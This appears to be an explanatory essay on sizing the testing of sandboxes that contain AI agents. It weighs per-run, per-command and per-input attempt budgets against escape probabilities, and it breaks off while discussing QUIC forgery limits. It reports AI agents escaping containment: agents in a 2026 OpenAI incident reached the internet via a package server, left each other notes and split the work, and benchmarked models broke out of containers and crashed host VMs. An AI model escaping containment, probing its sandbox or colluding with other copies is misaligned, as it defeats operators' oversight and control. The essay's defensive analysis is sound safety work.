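# How Much Testing Containment Needs Against an AI Agent That Makes Many Attempts

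## Why the number of attempts decides whether containment is safe

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can run commands, edit files and call other programs, often for hours, without anyone approving each step. Containing an agent means running those tools where they cannot affect anything outside a set boundary. The software or hardware that enforces the boundary is an isolation layer, usually called a "sandbox". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. They carry out the model's actions, such as editing a slide deck, and restrict what code it can run and what its actions can affect outside the sandbox.

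The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox, and only its actions go in. In the evaluation software that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released with *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a controlling program outside the sandbox passes in each command the model requests. AISI classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model gets, whether it can break out into the host machine, and what it can reach over the network. A sandbox can be strict on one axis and lax on another. For example, keeping an agent inside its virtual machine achieves little if it can still send anything it likes over the internet.

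Developers train models to behave, but Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Airlock* that such training lowers the risk without guaranteeing good behavior, and conclude that operators must treat the agent as potentially malicious. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, argues that a well-meaning model can still do damage if nothing around it limits its actions, and that an attacker who hijacks a model gains nothing if the system blocks the resulting action. Containment limits the agent's access to files, running processes, network connections and credentials.

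A team of human testers might try a few hundred ways through a containment layer before the money runs out. An agent can try millions, and AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* found that success at breaking out rises with the computing budget. The same layer can therefore pass an honest, competent test by people and still fail against the agent it was built to contain.

### What each kind of layer separates

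*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple way to contain a program. A hardware register holds the lowest memory address the program may use and the number of addresses it may use from there. The processor checks every memory reference against these limits. A single bit determines whether the running program may change the register, and only a supervisor program runs with that bit on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only by handing control to the supervisor at a planned entry point. If the hardware works, containment depends entirely on the supervisor making no mistakes with what the program passes to it.

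On a modern machine, the supervisor is the kernel, the core of an operating system such as Linux. The kernel controls memory, files and devices, and separates programs from each other and from the hardware. Programs use system calls to request services from the kernel, such as opening a file or sending a packet.

A container is a group of programs to which the kernel shows a restricted view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, defines containers as operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug in one is a bug in all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products and found that the kernel version visible inside the container-based one matched the host's exactly. Any published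 kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger therefore applies inside that sandbox until someone patches the host.

A hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, isolates whole operating systems from each other on one machine. Each virtual machine runs its own kernel on what looks like its own computer. Containers, by contrast, isolate processes within one operating system, as Stanford's security course CS155 explains. An agent that takes over the kernel inside its virtual machine controls only that virtual machine. To reach the host, it needs to exploit another flaw, perhaps in the hypervisor or in the emulated disks, network cards and displays that come with it.

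Those imitation devices require a lot of code. *Firecracker* (2020) reports that the popular combination of KVM and QEMU has more than a million lines of code and needs up to 270 distinct system calls. The paper describes a much smaller monitor, also called Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud division built and which runs microVMs. *SideKernel* (2026) defines a microVM as a stripped-down guest with a minimal Linux kernel. A microVM has only a few emulated devices and starts in a fraction of a second, so an operator can give every job its own machine.

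Intermediate designs include Google's gVisor, which intercepts a program's system calls and handles many of them in a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary process. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* places containers, gVisor and Firecracker on a spectrum by how much work each moves out of the host kernel. Other designs, such as WebAssembly, put the boundary inside a programming language's runtime. Operators also nest layers. AISI, for example, runs its breakout tests in containers inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes its container is still inside the virtual machine.

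Moving from containers towards microVMs generally leaves less shared code for an agent to attack, but it does not by itself make containment safe. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who set a recent OpenAI model against an off-the-shelf virtual machine and concluded that such a machine can no longer contain an agent with strong hacking skills. The tester blamed the attack surface, meaning everything in the isolation layer and its supporting services that the contained program can send input to. Even running the machine with a display increased the attack surface.

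### Stating a claim that somebody can check

Statements like "We tested the sandbox and found nothing" are common but nearly useless, because they don't give a number of attempts to compare with how many the agent will make. A more useful statement requires a few definitions.

An escape is any event in which the contained program reads, changes or reaches something outside the boundary. The definition is deliberately broad. In the 2026 incident that OpenAI describes, agents first got onto the internet through a software-package server that the company had let them use. This counts as an escape, even though they were allowed to use the server, because they reached something they were not supposed to have access to.

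An attempt is one try that could cause an escape. It can be a single input, a command or a whole run of the agent, so anyone who gives a figure has to say which. If an agent makes 1,000 runs of 1,000 commands each, it makes 1,000 attempts counted by run or a million counted by command. The same failure rate therefore implies 1,000 times as many expected failures if it is per command rather than per run.

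The attempt budget is the total number of attempts that the agent could make over a given period. An assurance claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that the chance of an escape within a given attempt budget is below a given figure. For example, the claim might be that the chance of an escape is below 1% over the next three months, during which the agent can send at most ten million inputs to this version of the hypervisor. Such a claim may be wrong, but it is specific enough to argue about.

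### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Write p for the chance that one attempt causes an escape. The chance that the attempt fails is 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one escape is whatever remains:

P(at least one escape) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Take a layer with p equal to one in a million, which sounds very good.

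| Attempts | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The human team, with its few hundred tries, would almost certainly report, accurately, that the layer held, but an agent with ten million tries would almost certainly get out. If each of n attempts has probability p of succeeding, the chance of escape is close to np while np is small, so ten times the attempts means about ten times the risk. The risk grows more slowly as n approaches 1/p. A million attempts at one in a million produce one escape on average, but that average includes agents that escape more than once, and 37% of the time there is no escape.

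Solving the formula for p shows how small p must be to support an assurance claim. Keeping the chance of escape under 1% across a million attempts, for example, requires a p of no more than about one in a hundred million. Nobody can read p directly from software, and testing can only put an upper limit on it.

Software given the same input in the same state, such as a hypervisor, will usually do the same thing, so a flaw is either there or not. The probability p comes from how the agent picks its attempts. If one in a million of the inputs it would choose triggers the flaw, p is one in a million. Because p depends on both the agent and the layer, a figure that testers obtained with one way of choosing inputs may not hold for an agent that chooses better.

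### Three assumptions, and what agents do to them

The formula assumes that p is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that the layer has a flaw this kind of attempt can reach, but real agents have violated all three assumptions.

The chance that an attempt succeeds, p, can change over time. OpenAI's review after the incident found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible. They searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced the habit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the same finding. A p measured early in such a run would have been too low by the end. Defenders also change p by patching, but not always by enough. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*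 (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that the upgrades OpenAI made after the first incident had proved insufficient.

Attempts stop being independent once one can learn from another. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work alone, left notes on the package server, shared the ways out that they had found and continued where others had stopped. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), an outside account by a cryptographer, also describes them using the server as a message board and dividing up the work. An attempt that starts from half of a working route can't be treated as an independent attempt with the original p. Security researchers call an attacker that bases each attempt on earlier results an adaptive adversary, and the formula will usually underestimate the risk from one. The formula can also overestimate the risk, because a thousand repeats of one input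 that always fails amount to about one attempt, and a clumsy agent may repeat itself a lot.

The assumption about reach is the easiest to overlook. A million malformed network packets cannot trigger a flaw in the display device, so p is zero for those attempts and that flaw, however long the test runs. The agent, however, can take a route the testers did not choose. At OpenAI, the route to the internet went through a supporting service. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the general condition that a sandbox is effective only if every relevant effect passes through it, and that one unfiltered channel or unsandboxed helper tool is enough to make it ineffective.

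The formula is still useful because it focuses discussion on the size of the attempt budget and quickly rules out hopeless cases. If the best defensible estimate of p multiplied by the attempt budget is one or more, the layer needs work before anyone debates how clever the agent is.

### Work factor, and why its inventors' readers should be careful

Comparing the number of tries with the strength of a defence is an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder took it from analysts of physical security, who called it work factor. It compares the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26^4, or 456,976, possibilities. An attacker who types one guess at a terminal every ten seconds needs about 53 days to try them all. Saltzer and Schroeder then imagine an attacker with a large computer that tries a million passwords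 per second and finishes in less than half a second. Any judgement that the password is safe therefore depends on an assumption about the attacker's speed.

That is very close to the situation with agents, but Saltzer and Schroeder listed work factor among the ideas that apply only imperfectly to computers. Many protection mechanisms have no list of passwords to try, and systematic attack on them may be logically impossible. The attacker then has to wait for a hardware fault or search for an error in the implementation, and they thought reliable estimates of how long that would take were "very difficult to make". Their reservation applies to agents because escaping from a container or virtual machine usually means searching for such an error, or for a misconfiguration, which is no easier to estimate.

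Smith (2012), looking back at the 1975 principles, thinks the doubt about work factor is now partly outdated. In the 1970s attackers often got in through flaws that seemed to have nothing to do with systematic trial and error. Since then security specialists have learned enough about other kinds of flaw to apply work factor more widely. But Smith warns that figures for different kinds of flaw are often hard to compare. Guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server are both searches by trial and error, but you can't infer much about a million tries at one from a million tries at the other. This is a strong reason to state the unit of attempt every time when testing containment, and to distrust any single number given for a whole sandbox.

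### Brute-force guessing and fuzzing

Brute-force guessing means trying candidates until one works. The attacker knows what a correct answer looks like and how many candidates exist, so the defender can calculate the work factor exactly. An attacker who never repeats a guess will find the four-letter password within 456,976 tries, while one who guesses at random and allows repeats has a 37% chance of not having found it by then. Attackers can also improve their guesses by using earlier results. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, an online textbook chapter, demonstrates this with a toy version of the German navy's Enigma cipher, in which each message has one of 17,576 three-letter keys and some keys are much more common than others. In one test, random guessing broke 3 messages in 100,000 attempts. Trying the keys that had come up most often before, and guessing at random only when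 those failed, broke 23 in the same number of attempts.

Fuzzing applies similar persistence to a program that has no password to guess. A tool called a fuzzer generates an input, runs the program on it, watches for a crash or other failure, and repeats, often millions of times. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program's code each input exercises, keep the inputs that reach something new, and alter those to make the next ones. Fuzzing suits isolation layers because it mostly tries improper ways in. Normal use does not, so, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out long before fuzzing became common, it does not reveal the errors that open such ways. Defenders run a fuzzer to find flaws before an attacker does, and an agent that can run code can do the same from inside. Nobody knows how many distinct ways a hypervisor can fail, so a fuzzer cannot work through a complete list of candidates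 as a password guesser can. Even after a billion inputs without a failure, there is a residual risk that the next one will reveal a flaw.

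## Counting the attempts an agent can make

An operator can work out an attempt budget from settings that most agent systems already have: how long a run may last, how many copies of the agent run at once, how often the system retries a failed task, and how many tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes) a run may use. Each setting limits the number of attempts, and the lowest limit is the budget. Which limit is lowest depends on the unit used to count attempts.

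In an invented example, an operator runs 20 copies of a coding agent around the clock for 90 days. Each run can last up to two hours and use up to 2.5 million tokens. Users submit 100 tasks a day, and the system retries a failed task up to twice. Each command uses about 5,000 tokens and takes at least ten seconds. A program the agent writes can send 1,000 inputs per second to the isolation layer.

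The retry rule allows 300 runs a day, but 20 copies have time for only 240, or 21,600 over the period. A two-hour run has time for 720 commands, but the tokens run out after 500, so the agent can issue 10.8 million commands in all. The token allowance doesn't limit inputs, because a program the agent has started runs without the model and uses no tokens. The program can send 7.2 million inputs in two hours, or about 156 billion across all the runs.

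| Unit of attempt | What sets the limit | Attempts in 90 days | Largest p that keeps the chance of escape under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Number of copies | 21,600 | 1 in 2.1 million |
| Command | Token allowance | 10.8 million | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| Input | Running time | 156 billion | 1 in 15 trillion |

All three rows describe the same agent over the same 90 days. They don't contradict each other, because a whole run is far more likely to end in an escape than a single input is to cause one. But comparing a figure from one row with a figure from another can mislead. For example, a team that has sent ten million inputs to a hypervisor has sent less than one ten-thousandth of the inputs that the agent could send. If the team compared its ten million inputs with the agent's 10.8 million commands, it might decide that its testing nearly matches the agent.

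The right unit for counting attempts depends on the flaw. If a permission is too wide, the agent either notices in a given run or doesn't, and repeating the same command adds nothing, so it makes sense to count runs. If the flaw is a bug that only a few strange inputs trigger, it makes sense to count inputs. A claim about a whole sandbox may therefore need more than one attempt budget.

The least certain assumption in the example is the rate of 1,000 inputs per second. The true rate could be a hundred times lower for a slow interface or a hundred times higher for a fast one, so the operator has to measure it. The budget also grows if programs can keep running after the run that started them ends. If the resulting number is too high, the operator can cap it, provided the cap is reliably enforced.

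### What human testers manage

A team testing by hand may make a few hundred attempts, but professional bug hunters rarely work only by hand. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues measured what people and machines find together. In November 2019 they split twelve people from US Cyber Command into two equal teams to look for bugs in an old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. Each team spent four days on two programs the researchers had picked, and four days on programs it chose freely from about a thousand others. For the freely chosen programs, the researchers encouraged the teams to give up quickly on hard ones.

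The participants mainly produced fuzzing harnesses, small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs to the software under test. The researchers then ran every harness three times, for 24 hours each time. The harnesses for the two assigned programs found between two and four bugs per team in each trial, and those for software the participants chose themselves found between 23 and 49.

The researchers reported time in days, so converting it to hours requires an assumption about the length of a working day. At eight hours a day, six people put in 192 person-hours over four days. They found one bug per 48 to 96 person-hours on the fixed programs and one per four to eight person-hours when the team could choose its programs. These bugs were crashes that a tool had counted as distinct, and many may have been useless to an attacker. The software was also four years old. The researchers concede that a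 thousand programs contain more bugs than two, but argue that this is why a team should spread its effort.

An isolation layer is more like the two fixed programs, since the agent can't swap it for an easier one. A sandbox with a dozen supporting services around it starts to resemble the free choice of targets. Nosco and colleagues mention another case of sustained work on one target, in which researchers at Google's Project Zero spent a year on Apple's Safari browser and found 26 bugs. Payouts from bug bounties, in which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws, are a poor guide to flaws found per person-hour, because the payment depends on how serious the flaw is.

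The machines in the experiment did 18,432 hours of computing to test the harnesses. On the same assumption of eight-hour days, the participants worked 768 hours, so each person-hour led to 24 hours of computing. Comparing a human team's few hundred tries with an agent's billions of inputs would therefore be unfair if the team also had fuzzers. Human labor was scarce because people had to choose the targets and write the harnesses. An agent that can do both removes that shortage and works around the clock.

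### How Common Criteria rates an attacker

Security evaluators already have a way to describe how much effort a product should withstand. The evaluation manual for Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for assessing the security of IT products, includes a points system for "attack potential", the effort an attack requires. Evaluators score each attack on five factors and add up the points.

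| Factor | Range of points | Where it assumes a human |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | It measures effort by the calendar, and parallel copies can shorten the calendar |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | It defines the levels for people |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | It grades a secret by which people have access to it |
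| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | Hardly at all: it concerns access and the risk of detection |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built kinds) | It counts hundreds of linked PCs as "specialised", worth 4 points |

A total below 10 means an attacker with Basic potential could carry out the attack. The next levels are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A product that claims to resist attackers of High potential fails if evaluators break it with an attack rated at 21 points.

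Suppose an attack would take one expert five months, using public information, unlimited access and a few hundred PCs. It scores 15 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment, a total of 25, so even a product with the highest rating need not resist it. Now suppose that 200 copies of an agent can divide the same work and finish within a day, on cloud machines that the operator routinely rents. The scores for time and equipment drop to zero, leaving only the 6 points for expertise, so the attack is rated Basic. Searching a large set of inputs can be divided this way, though not all work can, and the attempt budget matters most for that kind of search.

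The manual's example of a guessing attack also assumes a human attacker. Users choose a secret number of at least four digits, and the rules allow 5,026 four-digit numbers. A terminal locks after six wrong guesses, so an attacker who avoids the lock can make 60 guesses an hour and needs about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack one point and treats the mechanism as too weak to rate. The calculation assumes that the attacker uses one terminal at a time. Because each terminal locks separately, an attacker using 50 at once would need about 50 minutes on average.

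The scheme still has some use. Common Criteria warns that the point values have no mathematical proof behind them and may need adjusting for a particular technology, and that expertise or equipment can substitute for time. The window of opportunity applies well to agents, because a sandbox that the operator destroys after an hour gives less opportunity than one that lasts a month, as long as the agent can't carry its progress into the next one. Evaluators would mostly need to rescore time, expertise and equipment for an attacker that can copy itself. Until they do, a buyer can learn little about protection against such an attacker from an old certificate.

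### How success grows with repetition

Person-hours and points don't show how the chance of success grows as an agent keeps trying. The best data on this come from coding and mathematics, where a model can safely try the same problem thousands of times and a program can often check the answers.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many more problems models solved when given more tries, using models that are now long out of date. One model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one try each and 56% with 250 tries. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one try. A much smaller model solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. But a family of models with less training on code solved none of the contest problems, even with 10,000 tries. A try was a single answer in mathematics but a whole run with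 many steps in bug fixing.

These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, even if nobody could tell which one. Bay and Yearick (2026) argue in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the bottleneck is recognizing the right answer, and that taking a vote among a model's answers stops helping after a few dozen tries. This limit gives defenders little protection, because an agent that tries to read a file outside its boundary can usually tell whether it succeeded. The relevant figure for containment is therefore the chance of at least one success.

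If a model has a fixed success rate p on a single problem, the chance that all its attempts fail shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern for individual mathematics problems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, but success averaged over all the problems followed a power law. Once a model has solved most of the problems, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share by about the same factor, which is a much slower decline than an exponential one.

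This happens because the problems differ in difficulty. Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially, but the hardest problems increasingly dominate the average. Suppose three problems have success rates per attempt of 50%, 1% and 0.01%. After 100 attempts at each, the first is almost certainly solved, the second has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved and the third a 99% chance, for an average of 45%. After 10,000 attempts, the first two are almost certainly solved and the third has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved, so the average is 12%. Putting the mean success rate of 17% into the formula would have predicted an unsolved share of less than one in a hundred million after only 100 attempts.

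With many problems the pattern becomes regular. Suppose that, for small p, the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(α − 1), where α is a positive constant. Then, for large k,

share unsolved after k attempts = average of (1 − p)^k ≈ C × k^(−α)

where C is another constant. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. The idea is that after k attempts the unsolved problems are mostly those with p of about 1/k or less, and the share of such problems shrinks as k^(−α). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the success rates near zero must have this distribution.

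Meir and colleagues report that α is commonly below one. If α is 0.5, cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts. They also show that an attacker with several targets solves more problems with the same number of independent attempts by moving to another problem after every failure. Working on one problem until it is solved wastes effort on the hard ones. Nosco and colleagues' teams did better when they could move on, for much the same reason.

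The power law describes a collection of sandboxes, so it should not reassure an operator who has one sandbox with its own flaws. If an agent has a fixed chance of finding one of those flaws on each attempt, the chance that the sandbox survives still falls exponentially. Bay and Yearick prove that putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper bound on average success over a varied collection, as long as the order of the attempts does not matter. The bound does not apply to the weakest sandbox in the collection, which may be much worse than the average.

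Testers would like to forecast the result of a large trial from a small one. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tried to predict success at up to about 1,000 attempts from samples often much smaller, and compared their forecasts with 10,000 real attempts per problem. Fitting a power law to the early results worked badly, partly because the trend that dominates early may not dominate later. They got better forecasts by estimating how difficulty varied across the problems and making more of the sampled attempts on the hardest ones.

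Kazdan and colleagues' method assumes that the chance of success on each problem is fixed and that each attempt starts fresh. They explicitly exclude cases where the model reflects on its failures or adapts its next attempt to them, which an agent trying to escape a sandbox has strong reason to do.

### What SandboxEscapeBench measured

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks that measures whether agents can break out of containers. The researchers planted a known weakness in each task and told the agent to escape, normally without telling it what the weakness was. Each model had five runs per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

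Many runs cost about $1 each, so the 21,600 runs in the invented example would cost about $21,600, which a company or a serious criminal could afford. Each tenfold increase in the token allowance raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In the first round, no model solved the hardest tasks, which AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one or two hours.

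The researchers soon tested newer models with 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the earlier allowance. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved all 18 tasks at least once in five runs at each. The larger allowance may account for some of the improvement. Fourteen of the model's 90 runs failed, so its success rate was 100% by task but 84% by run.

In all 14 of those failures, the agent had crashed its own sandbox while trying to get out and could issue no more useful commands. The same thing happened in 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31 failed runs, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. Crashes typically came early, so a run could have most of its allowance left when the agent became unable to make another attempt. Counting tokens would overstate the number of attempts in such a run. But if the operator's system automatically restarts a crashed sandbox, the agent can keep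 making attempts.

Marchand and colleagues score a crash as a failure because, they reason, it would attract attention in real use and stop the agent. That depends on whether anybody is watching. In 18 of the 75 crashes they identified, the whole virtual machine around the container stopped responding. The benchmark counts those 18 as failures, but they are escapes under the broad definition of escape used here, because the agent changed something outside its container.

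The benchmark measures what agents can do when a sandbox has a weakness, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a well-kept sandbox is to have one. The planted weaknesses were all of known kinds, and nobody tested for unknown flaws or for escapes from a virtual machine. There was no monitoring, and the agent did not need to be stealthy. These conditions favor the agent. However, the agent was held back by having no web search and no memory between runs, and the researchers expect that more elaborate agents might do better. During development, models also found four ways out that the designers had not intended, even though the designers were watching for shortcuts.

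The paper's most useful warning for testers is that tests with small token budgets can miss vulnerabilities. The smooth rise in success is an average over many weaknesses, and a single weakness may show no successes until the budget is large enough. A failure to escape with, say, 100,000 tokens therefore does not rule out a vulnerability. Five runs may not reveal one either, because an agent that escapes in one run out of five on average has a 33% chance of failing all five times.

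### Fresh starts, long runs and shared notes

A hundred short runs and one run a hundred times as long can use the same number of tokens but still be very different tests. Marchand and colleagues found that on some tasks, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the agent had to do a minimum amount of work before it could succeed. A hundred runs that all stop short of that minimum will all fail, and the formula for repeated attempts does not account for this. On other tasks, the successful runs varied widely in length, as if the agent might find the answer by chance at any time. On those tasks, many short runs may do better than one long one.

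Fresh runs with no shared memory come closest to the independent attempts in the formula. Each run has the same chance of success if the agent, the layer and the allowance stay the same. But these runs are wasteful, because each one has to explore the same sandbox from scratch.

In a long run, an agent can build on what it has already found. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research team, tested agents for at least 12 hours on each of 134 difficult tasks, none of them about containment. Continuous work beat independent restarts. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time, and results from the first six and a half hours closely predicted those for the rest of the 12 hours. Progress on single tasks was much less regular, and some runs went a long time without improving before a sudden breakthrough. If an agent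 makes no progress on one sandbox for six hours, a tester therefore has little reason to expect the same of the next six.

*EdgeBench* may exaggerate the advantage of a long run in a sandbox. Its tasks gave agents plenty of feedback, such as test results and scores, while a good isolation layer may return only refusals. A long run can also get stuck on a bad idea. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) cites work in which successive attempts did worse than parallel ones, partly because the model explored less. Testers therefore can't assume that either long runs or parallel attempts are the harsher test, and they should try both for an important claim.

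Attempts by copies that share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did in the 2026 incident, are harder to count because they are not independent. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that each additional agent in an interacting group contributes less independent evidence, whereas independent samples keep their full value. So a thousand communicating copies may try fewer distinct things than a thousand isolated ones, but sharing may also let them get further with each. For a cautious estimate, getting further matters more, because an escape needs only one complete route.

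Similarity between test runs also affects how much testers learn. Bay and Yearick use a formula from survey statistics, in which n attempts with an average correlation ρ between their results are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones when the aim is to estimate an average success rate. With ρ at 0.1, a thousand attempts are worth about ten. The correlation they have in mind comes mainly from repeating the same problems, some easy and some hard. A tester who wants to know how often an agent escapes across a company's many sandbox configurations will therefore learn little from a thousand runs on one of them. The discount applies only to the estimate. It gives no reason to divide the agent's attempt budget by a hundred.

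If copies can communicate, the operator should record how many there are, what they can share and how many tokens they can use in total. In a relevant test, a group of agents has the same total token allowance and means of sharing. A thousand failures by agents that each start from nothing are weak evidence that a thousand agents sharing notes would also fail.

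## Setting and enforcing a limit on attempts

An operator who can't test a layer against 156 billion inputs, the largest budget in the invented example, can stop the agent from sending that many. Login systems and encrypted connections have limited attempts this way for years. Their designers estimate how many guesses a secret can withstand, then decide what the system will do once an attacker has used them up. The second decision matters as much as the first, because an attacker who can reset the count can keep guessing.

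### Online and offline guessing

In online guessing, an attacker at a website's login page must send every guess to the site, so the site can slow the attacker down or refuse to answer. Offline guessing starts with a stolen password file. Sites normally store passwords only as hashes, scrambled values that are very hard to turn back into the original, so the attacker hashes one candidate after another on a private machine and looks for a match. The site can make each offline guess slower by choosing a slower hashing method, but it can't count the guesses or stop them.

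Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014), in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, estimated that a password is probably safe from online guessing if it survives about a million guesses, and from offline guessing if it survives about a hundred trillion. At one guess every ten seconds, a million guesses take 116 days. An offline attacker would have to make ten million guesses per second to reach a hundred trillion in the same time.

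Between those two figures, extra password strength adds almost no protection. A password that takes a billion guesses to find is no safer in practice than one that takes two million, because an online attacker gives up before finding either and an offline attacker finds both. A later article, *Pushing on String*, calls this range the "don't care" region. Florêncio and colleagues checked which reported breaches had involved offline attacks and found that such attacks are less common than most people believe.

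If the limit on attempts is strict enough, a secret doesn't need to be very strong. In *Do Strong Web Passwords Accomplish Anything?*, Florêncio, Herley and Coskun concluded that about 20 bits of strength makes brute force against a single account unrealistic if the site has something like a "three strikes" rule. Twenty bits means about a million equally likely possibilities, so three guesses have about a 1 in 350,000 chance of succeeding. The limit gives less protection when an attacker can try many accounts. An attacker who makes three guesses at each of a million accounts can expect to get into about three of them.

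### What happens after 100 failures

The current US rules are in the *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* chapter of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B, 2025). They allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with a given password or code generator on one account. The site must then disable that password or generator, and the owner has to register it again before using it. NIST chose 100 by weighing the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the right one.

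NIST also ties other requirements to the limit. A site's list of banned passwords should be long enough to exclude the ones an attacker would probably try before reaching the limit, and NIST sees little benefit in making it much longer. For codes sent to a user's phone, the limit is required only if the code is shorter than 64 bits. A 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possibilities, too many to guess by trying to log in.

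Under one of the rules, a site that sends a new code must not reset the count of failed attempts. Otherwise, an attacker could keep requesting new codes and guessing indefinitely, with the same one-in-a-million chance on each random guess.

A patient attacker can still make more guesses in total than the limit, because it applies only to consecutive failures and NIST recommends that sites disregard earlier failures once the owner logs in. If the owner logs in every day, an attacker can make 99 guesses between logins, or about 36,000 in a year. That is far below a million but about 360 times the limit.

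For a PIN that unlocks a security device, the limit is ten failures, after which the user needs a different device. Ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN have a one in a thousand chance of success. Fingerprint and face readers must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try after five failures, or after ten if the reader can detect fakes. After 50 failures, or 100 with fake detection, the reader must stop accepting attempts. NIST also requires that a reader wrongly accept no more than one impostor in 10,000. That rate applies to people who make no effort to imitate the owner, so it is a poor guide to a skilled forger's chances over 50 tries.

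People who approve requests can be worn down too. Attackers have sent users repeated login requests until somebody approved one to make the requests stop, which NIST calls "authentication fatigue". NIST no longer accepts a method in which the user only compares two codes and taps to approve, and it recommends limiting the number of notifications. An operator who has staff approve an agent's requests to leave its sandbox faces the same problem, because each request is an attempt and staff may pay less attention to later ones.

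Other rules limit the rate of guessing but not the total. OWASP's *Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, from version 4 of a checklist for web applications, allows up to 100 failures an hour on one account, or 876,000 a year. CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts* reproduces a NIST requirement for contractors that leaves both the number of failures and the period to the organization. When someone reaches the limit, the system can lock the account for a while, lock it until an administrator steps in, delay the next try or alert somebody. Most automatic locks are temporary, because otherwise an attacker could shut out legitimate users by failing on purpose.

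### A limit per minute can still allow a likely success

FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for products that perform encryption, stated its limits as probabilities. A random login attempt had to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of success, and all the attempts possible within one minute had to have a combined chance of less than one in 100,000. *A Comparison of the Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Snouffer, Lee and Oldehoeft, 2001) describes this as the first time the standard had set a required strength for authentication.

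A product close to both limits could accept about ten guesses a minute, giving an attacker roughly a one in 100,000 chance of getting in each minute. Over 90 days, or 129,600 minutes, an attacker who keeps guessing at a freshly random secret has a 73% chance of getting in. A product could therefore meet both requirements and still be breached by a machine that keeps guessing, unless its makers also limited the total number of guesses or somebody noticed the attempts.

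FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2 in September 2019, and NIST set September 21, 2026 as the date on which remaining approvals under the old version would become historical. The new version refers to an international standard for most of its requirements. For authentication, *CMVP Approved Authentication Mechanisms* (Schaffer, 2020) directs vendors to SP 800-63B and expects them to justify any departure from it. It contains no probabilities of its own, so vendors now start from guidance based on counting failures.

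### Why encrypted connections count forgeries

Designers of encryption protocols start from a tolerated risk and calculate how many attempts to permit. Modern encryption attaches to each message a short check value, called a tag, that only someone with the secret key can reliably produce. The receiver works out what the tag should be and rejects the message if its tag doesn't match. An attacker without the key can still send invented messages and hope that one passes. Each message has a tiny chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes adds up over billions of messages.

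TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, closes the connection after one failed check, so an attacker gets a single guess per connection. QUIC, a newer protocol that also carries web traffic, ignores bad packets and continues. If one bad packet could end a QUIC connection, anyone able to slip a packet into the traffic could cut people off. The price of tolerating bad packets is that QUIC has to count them. The RFC Editor's *Using TLS to Secure QUIC*, the standard also called RFC 9001, gives these limits:

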